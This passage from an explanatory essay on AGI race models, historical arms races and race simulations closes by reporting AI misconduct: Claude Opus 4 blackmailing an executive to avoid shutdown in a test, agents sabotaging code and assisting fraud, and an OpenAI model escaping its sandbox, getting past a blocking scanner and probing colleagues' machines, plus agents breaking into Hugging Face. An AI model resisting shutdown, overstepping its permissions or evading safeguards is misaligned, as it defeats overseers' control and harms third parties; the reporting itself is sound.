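where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *k* is the speed of safety progress (0.69 if the risk halves every year). The table shows what this implies.

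| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch. If progress is fast, the system is soon safe enough, and if it is slow, people die while waiting for little improvement. People who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer, because most of the extra 1,360 years lie far ahead. A better quality of life after launch favours launching earlier.

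For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI is available and then pausing for some months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, when researchers can study the real system. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan depends on their results instead of setting a fixed date. Developers should launch soon if the tests keep going well and hold back if they don't. Waiting again has option value, but it also does more harm in this model.

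He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful developers or to secret military projects. If hardware kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

The most disputed assumption is that only people alive today count. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that living people care about more than their own lifespans, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, and said he wouldn't endorse the paper's perspective as the whole truth but was working out what followed from one part of a more complicated view. Another critic pointed out that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls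 the AI.

Counting future generations makes the recommended wait much longer. If only humanity's survival matters, and the risk of extinction without superintelligence is 0.1% a year, that risk replaces the ordinary death rate in the formula and *m*₁ drops out. If safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, people should then launch when the risk is about 0.9%, instead of 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, they should wait 29 years instead of eight months. Binder (2021) weighed similar risks against each other in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Much of the disagreement about how long to wait is therefore about whose lives count, which safety tests cannot settle.

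### A rival who might build first

So far the developer has been free to wait. Now suppose that a rival might build AGI during the year, with the same 10% risk of disaster, and keep all the gains. The developer who waited would get nothing if the rival succeeded and would suffer the full loss if it failed, so being overtaken is worth −50. If the rival's chance of building is *r*, waiting is worth

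81 × (1 − *r*) − 50 × *r* = 81 − 131*r*.

Building now is still worth 40, so waiting is the worse choice once *r* exceeds 41/131, or about 31%. This threshold depends on how badly the loser fares, and would rise to about 48% if a successful rival shared half of its gains.

The example treats the rival's chance of building as a fixed number, but the rival is making the same calculation. If two developers each think there is a 40% chance that the other will build, both will build at once, and each will then seem to have been right. Game theory studies such choices, in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

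### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

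The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by *ε*. These effects balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

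Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

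When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, so teams take fewer risks. Less enmity between teams also reduces risk, and adding teams usually increases it. Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know how capable they or their rivals are than when they know neither. A team that knows it is weak has good reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has good reason to drop precautions.

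These results all assume that any increase in safety slows a team down, and that teams choose once and can't react to one another. The first assumption is plausible for a long programme of tests, but less so for safety work that also makes a product more useful. The second matters a great deal for the result about knowledge, because a team that could see its rival slow down might slow down too.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models a race in which each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In this model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

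They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level, but that firms still race above it. The earlier example shows how this can be rational. If the chance of disaster were 20%, building AGI would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20, and a developer with no rivals would refuse. But a firm that expected somebody else to build it anyway would face −100 by staying out, so it would do better to build. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

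The result depends on the belief that a firm can't make itself safer by staying out, and it gives governments reason to choose remedies carefully. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may increase safety as well as speed, so the researchers see merit in reducing the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly may also lead others to slow down.

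*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during takeoff. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. If all three instead followed a common level of research effort, chosen to serve their joint interests, this would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

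The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan asks why labs would go so fast. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and each would rather have its profits sooner. At the racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the danger by 8.3% on Gan's measure, but these two motives would justify forgoing a reduction of only about 0.75%. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership. This result is partly built into the model, because Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the labs choose the assumed speed. If takeoff would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no level makes them choose it.

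In this model, a month of delay is valuable because safety researchers keep learning during it. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff could be more dangerous, since people would spend longer with risky systems. The race models depend on the same premise about learning as the simple example.

Gan also models a single lab adopting the slower pace on its own. Its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule. Real labs publish their discoveries late or not at all, but if they all published immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the common pace without a rule requiring it.

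### Whether a worse disaster would stop the race

One might expect people to race less as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. Two players can each deploy AGI. The system is safe with probability *π* and is then worth *V*. Otherwise, each player loses *D*. Deploying it costs *I*, and the player who comes second gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are:

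leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But deploying AGI has a positive expected value for the leader only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy AGI even though they expect a loss from it.

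Suppose that AGI is 90% likely to be safe, a disaster costs each player 500, deployment costs 9 and the follower gets nothing. Players will rush to deploy AGI if it is worth more than 10, but the leader can expect to gain only if it is worth more than about 66. If the disaster's cost doubles to 1,000, players will still rush when AGI is worth more than 10, but the leader can expect to gain only if it is worth more than about 121. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region, the range of values for which players rush even though the leader expects to lose.

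The algebra is right, but it relies on a strong assumption. A player who doesn't lead becomes a follower, so the rival is certain to deploy, and at the same level of risk. This is equivalent to setting *r* at 100% in the earlier example. If the rival might also hold back, the loss from a disaster no longer cancels out. Doubling that loss in the example from 500 to 1,000 raises the threshold at which waiting stops being the better choice from a 31% chance that the rival builds to about 50%. Tan says that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is taken for granted. The model therefore describes well what happens once both sides have given up on restraint, but it can't show that they have to give up. It also omits the value of learning more before deciding, which Tan leaves for later work.

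Tan's model is more persuasive about developers who believe they are safer than their rivals. Such a developer gains an extra *D* × (its own chance of being safe − the rival's chance) by going first, where *D* is the harm from a disaster. If it thinks its system has a 95% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 90% chance, and *D* is 500, the extra gain is 25. In this case a worse disaster strengthens the case for racing, so the people most afraid of AI may hurry the most. Two developers can easily each believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

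Tan considers two main remedies. A regulator could require a deposit that the leader would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified system. But to close the gap completely, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the disaster, and nobody could pay that if the disaster were global ruin. Alternatively, the players could agree in advance that the winner will share the prize. In the numerical example, a follower's share of about 46% would be enough to remove the incentive to deploy too early. Tan predicts that a smaller AI disaster wouldn't stop the race, because the winner's prize would be as large as before.

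Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, where the winner takes all. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state causes none, but it is less likely to win.

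The chance of winning also depends on the leader's head start and on how much luck can offset it. For two equally capable states and little luck (0.1 on the model's scale), the formulas give the following thresholds.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Both must race if *C* is below | Both pause, whatever the other does, if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | Never | 2.0 |

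In the top row, the winner takes all. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each state will race whatever the other does. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each will pause even if the other races. In between, each wants to do what the other does, so they will pause only if they trust each other. As the winner's advantage shrinks, both thresholds fall and a pause becomes easier to sustain. *Racing to the Precipice* in effect set *C* to zero, so in that model a catastrophe was never worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

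The states may also be unequal. Suppose the winner takes all, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states did the same thing. If *C* is 2, the leader prefers to pause even if its rival races. But the rival then races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. A leader that pauses for good reasons may therefore give a trailing rival its best chance of winning.

The model assumes that a state that pauses can still win and that its superintelligence will be perfectly safe, so two states that both pause lose only speed. A real moratorium might postpone the benefits for decades and still leave some risk at the end, so the model overstates how easily a ban would suit both sides. Its result about the winner's advantage doesn't depend on these assumptions, because a smaller prize gives states less reason to race, however much they would lose by pausing. The opinion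 polls and government summits that Roussel and colleagues cite suggest that fear of losing control has grown, but they don't establish whether decision-makers would put *C* at 1 or 10.

### Seeing a rival stop

In both of these models, each side chooses once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep developing until they choose to stop, after which they can't restart. Every advance brings some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. At first, a firm gains enough from going further to justify the risk. Later it would rather stop, provided its rival does too. This point comes roughly when the risk of disaster from another month of development exceeds the percentage by which that month would raise the firm's future profits.

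If each firm can see at once when the other stops, and both know they are rational, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes dangerous, and both may race until there is a disaster. They may also do so if each strongly suspects the other would never stop. With enough trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

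Better monitoring can also keep both firms from stopping when trust is moderate. A firm that would soon find out if its rival stopped may prefer to wait for that news before stopping itself. If both firms reason this way, neither stops first. Even faster monitoring removes the temptation to wait.

In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. They assume that the level of AI society can handle safely rises at a steady rate. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays below this threshold, but above it, existing systems keep creating risk even during a pause. Suppose that racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and that safety improves half as fast as AI can. Two firms starting at the threshold would then do better to advance only as fast as safety improves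 if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10% a year.

The firms may race anyway. When the risk is low, only racing is stable in the model. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable. A more dangerous technology can thus produce restraint between firms that care only about profits, which is the opposite of Tan's result. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy AGI whatever happens, whereas here each firm can respond to the other, and the threat of a future race helps keep both slow.

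This also changes how information affects risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more knowledge made teams take more risks, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy is the problem, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible because knowledge is most useful when people can act on it, and the older model gave teams no chance to. The newer model's assumption that firms can react seems closer to the truth for AI companies, which can change their plans from month to month.

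### Sabotage as a danger and as a deterrent

Even a state that expects to win the race might not finish it safely. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman treat the three dangers they see in a race (war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home) as barriers that a state has to get past in turn. They don't estimate the odds, but if a state had an 80% chance of getting past each barrier it reached, its chance of getting past all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

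The first risk is war, because a rival that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might attack a superintelligence project before it was complete. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the conflict limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely if it needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, but then the race is close and neither side can count on winning.

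Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other did, and races only because it fears the other won't. This situation corresponds to the middle range in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify an agreement to hold back, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy.

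That is probably the weakest part of their case. As Gan notes, a frontier lab uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. An inspector who found a large data centre would still have to work out how its chips were being used.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a policy based on the threat of sabotage. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the cold-war doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres to sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Neither side has much to gain from trying to pull far ahead if it expects the other to wreck the attempt.

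The models suggest that a believable threat of sabotage could make waiting the better choice. In the worked example, a developer should wait if its rival has less than about a 31% chance of building AGI in the meantime, and the threat could bring the chance below that. It would also undermine the assumption behind Tan's suicide region that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy.

But *The Manhattan Trap* gives reasons to think that a state might carry out its threat of sabotage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might be more willing to attack with conventional weapons or computer viruses because these seem less likely than nuclear weapons to provoke full-scale retaliation. The country under attack might still consider full-scale retaliation justified. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes,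 when it may still be unclear what the rival is building or how close it is.

Hidden progress makes this harder. If a lab's best models stay inside the company for months, a foreign government may be judging the threat from outdated systems. Better intelligence could create what Tan calls "breakout" instability, where a state that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy its own unsafe system first. The threat of sabotage might prevent this if each side could stop the other's project in time, but both would need to know how much time they had. Deterrence, much like the treaty that Katzke and Futerman prefer, therefore needs a reliable way to tell what is happening inside a rival's data centres.

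## Historical precedents and simulated races

No race to AGI has finished yet, so people have looked for evidence outside the models in earlier contests over dangerous technologies, and in games and experiments where players act out a race.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test, on 16 July 1945, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. This is probably the closest historical match to the first-mover premise, since one state alone had the most powerful weapon ever made. Yet the monopoly didn't give the United States lasting control. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

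Historians' explanations start with the small number of bombs. In August 1945 American factories were making them as fast as they could, and National Geographic (2020) reports that a third was only days from being ready when Japan surrendered. After the war, production faltered. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that when Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, one person in the room thought he "looked grim and gray". Planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. The armed forces had neither the components for that many nor the teams to assemble the few they had.

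The United States would also have had trouble delivering its atomic bombs. Strategic Air Command, the bomber force founded in 1946, struggled to work out how to use its small arsenal, and Soviet defences might have shot down many of its aircraft. The Soviet Union could make threats too, since American planners thought its army could reach the Rhine within a day and soon occupy all of Europe except Britain and Scandinavia.

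Politics also held the United States back. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate* explains that Americans in 1949 saw atomic bombs as weapons for aggression and surprise attacks, which conflicted with their constitutional and military practice, even as they came to value the monopoly as a cheap way of keeping order. Some historians have argued that Truman bombed Japan partly to impress the Soviet leadership and discourage it from expanding. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* considers this thesis overstated. If Truman did have that aim, he largely failed to achieve it.

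Finally, *Are you really in a race?*, an essay comparing nuclear history with AI, says that the Soviet Union could catch up in four years only because its espionage took so much from the Manhattan Project. One American estimate had been a decade. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that the Soviet test surprised even the forecasters who had got the timing basically right.

The shortage of bombs resulted partly from restraint, which makes it weaker evidence. A government bent on conquest would have kept up wartime production. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets, and it still didn't attack. So the monopoly is good evidence that a country with a great advantage may choose not to use it, but it doesn't show what a more ruthless country could have done.

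Some of these obstacles would be smaller for AGI. Every bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, but a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Delivery would still be a problem for physical tasks, such as finding submarines, but much less so for attacks on computer networks. Political restraint might hold back an elected government with an obedient AGI, but there is little reason to expect restraint from a misaligned AGI. Espionage could help followers even more than it did in the 1940s. Soviet scientists with stolen designs still had to build reactors, while a thief who copies a model's parameters has the finished model and needs only the computers to run it.

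The biggest difference is that AGI could help design its successor. Having nuclear weapons didn't make American physicists work any faster in 1949. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore weak evidence about self-reinforcing leads, and self-reinforcement produced nearly all the runaway leads in Sytsma's simulations. The monopoly is a better guide to a slow takeoff in which rivals have years to catch up by stealing or copying the technology.

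Some early leads have lasted much longer. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had captured the Aztec capital. Spain then ruled Mexico for three hundred years and kept other European powers out, although it couldn't do so in the rest of the Americas. The Spaniards had steel, guns and horses. They also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war.

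The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is reasonable evidence that a small group can take over a much larger society. But the two sides had developed separately for thousands of years, and the Aztecs had no time to copy Spanish technology before they lost. A company six months ahead of its competitors is in a very different position.

### Racing against a rival who isn't

The Manhattan Project was part of a race against Germany, but Germany was not racing to build a bomb. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium nucleus, and Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb before anyone else. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, who approved an atomic programme in October 1941. But in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme.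 His advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

*Are you really in a race?* adds that Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading physicist, couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The Americans worried about this too, but went ahead with their first test despite what they considered a small risk. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that they might have accepted less risk without the supposed race. Fear of a German bomb had started the American project, but Germany had been out of the war for ten weeks by the time of the test.

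The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists grants that the scientists were surely right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Germany's chance of building one first was close to zero, but the scientists had no reliable way to find that out, and a Nazi monopoly would have been far worse than an unnecessary American bomb.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is harder to excuse. American analysts believed that the Soviet Union would soon have enough intercontinental missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Air Force and the CIA expected it to have several hundred by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the actual number at four, when the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Army and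 Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined their objections and kept the true Soviet figure secret for years.

Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst at RAND, spent seventy-hour weeks reading secret studies of the problem. He and a colleague declined to join RAND's generous pension scheme because neither expected to live long enough to collect. Nearly everything he read rested on the same wrong number, so his access to secrets helped him little. *Are you really in a race?* compares the mood at RAND with that among people who now worry about AI, who can also feel that they know something urgent that outsiders don't. Its rough guess is that the two mistakes brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by around five years. Both figures are speculative because they depend on what governments would have done without those mistakes.

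States have also held back from weapons they could have built. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 it signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed too, but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders believed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat.

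The American decision to give up biological weapons shows that a great power can stop, and stopping didn't lead to its defeat even though the Soviet Union carried on. But the United States still had its nuclear weapons, and nobody expected biological weapons to be very profitable. A country that gave up AGI would be giving up much more. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspections, so neither side had a good way to check its suspicions about the other.

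Fears about a rival's progress may again exceed the evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a widespread belief in the United States that the race is already under way. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun, despite what politicians and executives were saying. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people in the West panicked, although several analysts favoured tighter export controls over a faster American programme. Another mistaken belief like the missile gap would be most likely to arise about a secret project, because foreigners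 couldn't test its models as they can test those a company has released.

How much weight these stories deserve depends on how people choose them. *Are you really in a race?* warns against imaginary races, so it focuses on them. Another of its examples is the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. The Soviet Union built only 93 of the type in question, and they couldn't reach the continental United States. But the essay also mentions errors in the other direction, such as the estimate that a Soviet atomic bomb would take a decade. Someone who collected only cases of complacency could make hurrying look wise. These examples show that clever people with access to secrets can imagine a race, but a handful of chosen cases can't show how often they do.

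### Tabletop exercises

Games let people rehearse an AI race that hasn't happened. One of the longest-running is Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI.

The game's three lead facilitators, drawing on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, found that races tended to make the situation unstable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

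An independent party drew these lessons from structured interviews with the facilitators, so they are the judgments of three experienced observers, not a tally of how the games ended. They also depend on the rules. If every team starts out wanting to build transformative AI, it isn't surprising that many of them race. The players' continued attempts to make agreements are more informative.

RAND has run many similar exercises. By late 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, it had held 52 sessions using nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is an average of about 13 players. They included policymakers, researchers and people from industry. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

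*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises the most relevant results, which come from six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players advise the American president. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

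Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, fast enough that the government would have to cut short its usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Many players wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims for itself, an ability American officials had lacked during the missile gap.

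This fits the idea that belief in a winner-take-all contest makes people more willing to race, but it isn't proof, because the beliefs weren't randomly assigned. A player who already favoured confrontation with China may have used the first-mover argument to justify it. Predd and colleagues also describe tendencies without counting how many players fell on each side. Players know from the start of the scenario that China is sprinting, so we can't tell whether they would have started a race on weaker evidence. They also didn't have to live with the consequences of their advice, so they may have gambled more freely than officials would, or found it easier to be generous to a rival.

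### Laboratory races

Laboratory experiments can offer real money, though usually not much. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more that round. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

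At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 units if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%.

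Safe play was still hard to sustain, because a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always chose Safe. Even with the 90% maximum, a player who made one Unsafe choice could expect about 99 units from a nine-round race, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout.

The main analysis covered 338 people. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no such difference. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks also didn't predict how they played.

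Players did seem to respond to their rival's last move. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just chosen it. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and in the type of analysis they had planned beforehand, it was weaker and just short of statistical significance. It is still consistent with the models in which each side races mainly because it expects the other to.

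The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe than leaders were, and if anything they were less likely to. The effect of falling behind appears once the analysis accounts for what both players did in the previous round. Even then, it applies mainly when both had just played Safe, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

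The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that the one-chance argument is about. A player who always chose Safe could never suffer a setback, and one player's accident didn't hurt the other. In a race to AGI, a careful developer could still die in a disaster caused by a careless one. That might make people more cautious, because they would be endangering everyone, or it might make caution seem pointless, as in Tan's model. We can't tell from an experiment with a bonus of at most £5 which effect would be stronger when a country's future is at stake.

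In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People averaged 56%, and the three Gemini models chose it most often, at 73% to 83%. People also played in more varied ways than most of the models, which stuck to a few patterns. For instance, nearly all the races between Claude models began with both sides choosing Safe.

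These figures can change a lot with how the prompt describes the executive a model is playing, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking of how responsibly each model would behave in a real race. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe about 20% of the time when it was in the lead and the prompt didn't describe the executive. When the prompt described an executive with a strong taste for risk, this rose to 63%.

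A model may also make plausible moves without working out their effects. Pham and colleagues tested this on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They then set the game in different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Some of the stories changed how the model played when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, although the game was the same.

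## Do failures of weaker systems teach enough?

A model that plays the same game differently when the story around it changes is hard to test, because developers have to predict its behaviour in other settings from its behaviour in one. The third premise of the one-chance argument is that such predictions will fail in the most important case, when developers go from systems that can't take over to the first one that can. Yudkowsky and his critics argued about this largely by analogy, but since 2025 AI companies have had real failures to learn from.

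Both sides can cite one early failure. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was also having an affair. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, the model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence. Anthropic later explained that nearly all its alignment training had consisted of chat conversations, and that this wasn't enough for a model acting as an agent.

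The repair went better. Training the model on examples of safe behaviour helped only a little, but training it on conversations in which an assistant gave principled advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma helped more. Anthropic says the blackmail has since disappeared. The model apparently applied what it had learned about advising others to its own conduct, which is the kind of transfer optimists hope for. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) described four other failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

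### A model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier tests had missed. Previous models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one exercise OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the instructions for the benchmark (a standard test) called for a public post. After about an hour the model had found a way out of its sandbox, the isolated virtual computer it was working on, and posted the results publicly. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, other people had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own entries, so OpenAI couldn't undo even this trivial leak.

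On another occasion the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model found a way past it and said so to the user and in its written reasoning.

OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, though OpenAI gave no figures. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including attempts to connect to other employees' machines for no good reason. OpenAI reported that doing better on the new tests also made the model safer in real use, and it restored limited access.

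This is roughly how learning from weaker systems is supposed to work, but the conditions were favourable. The model didn't hide what it was doing, and it couldn't prevent OpenAI from suspending it. An AI able to take irreversible control might hide its actions or be able to prevent its suspension.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators established that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

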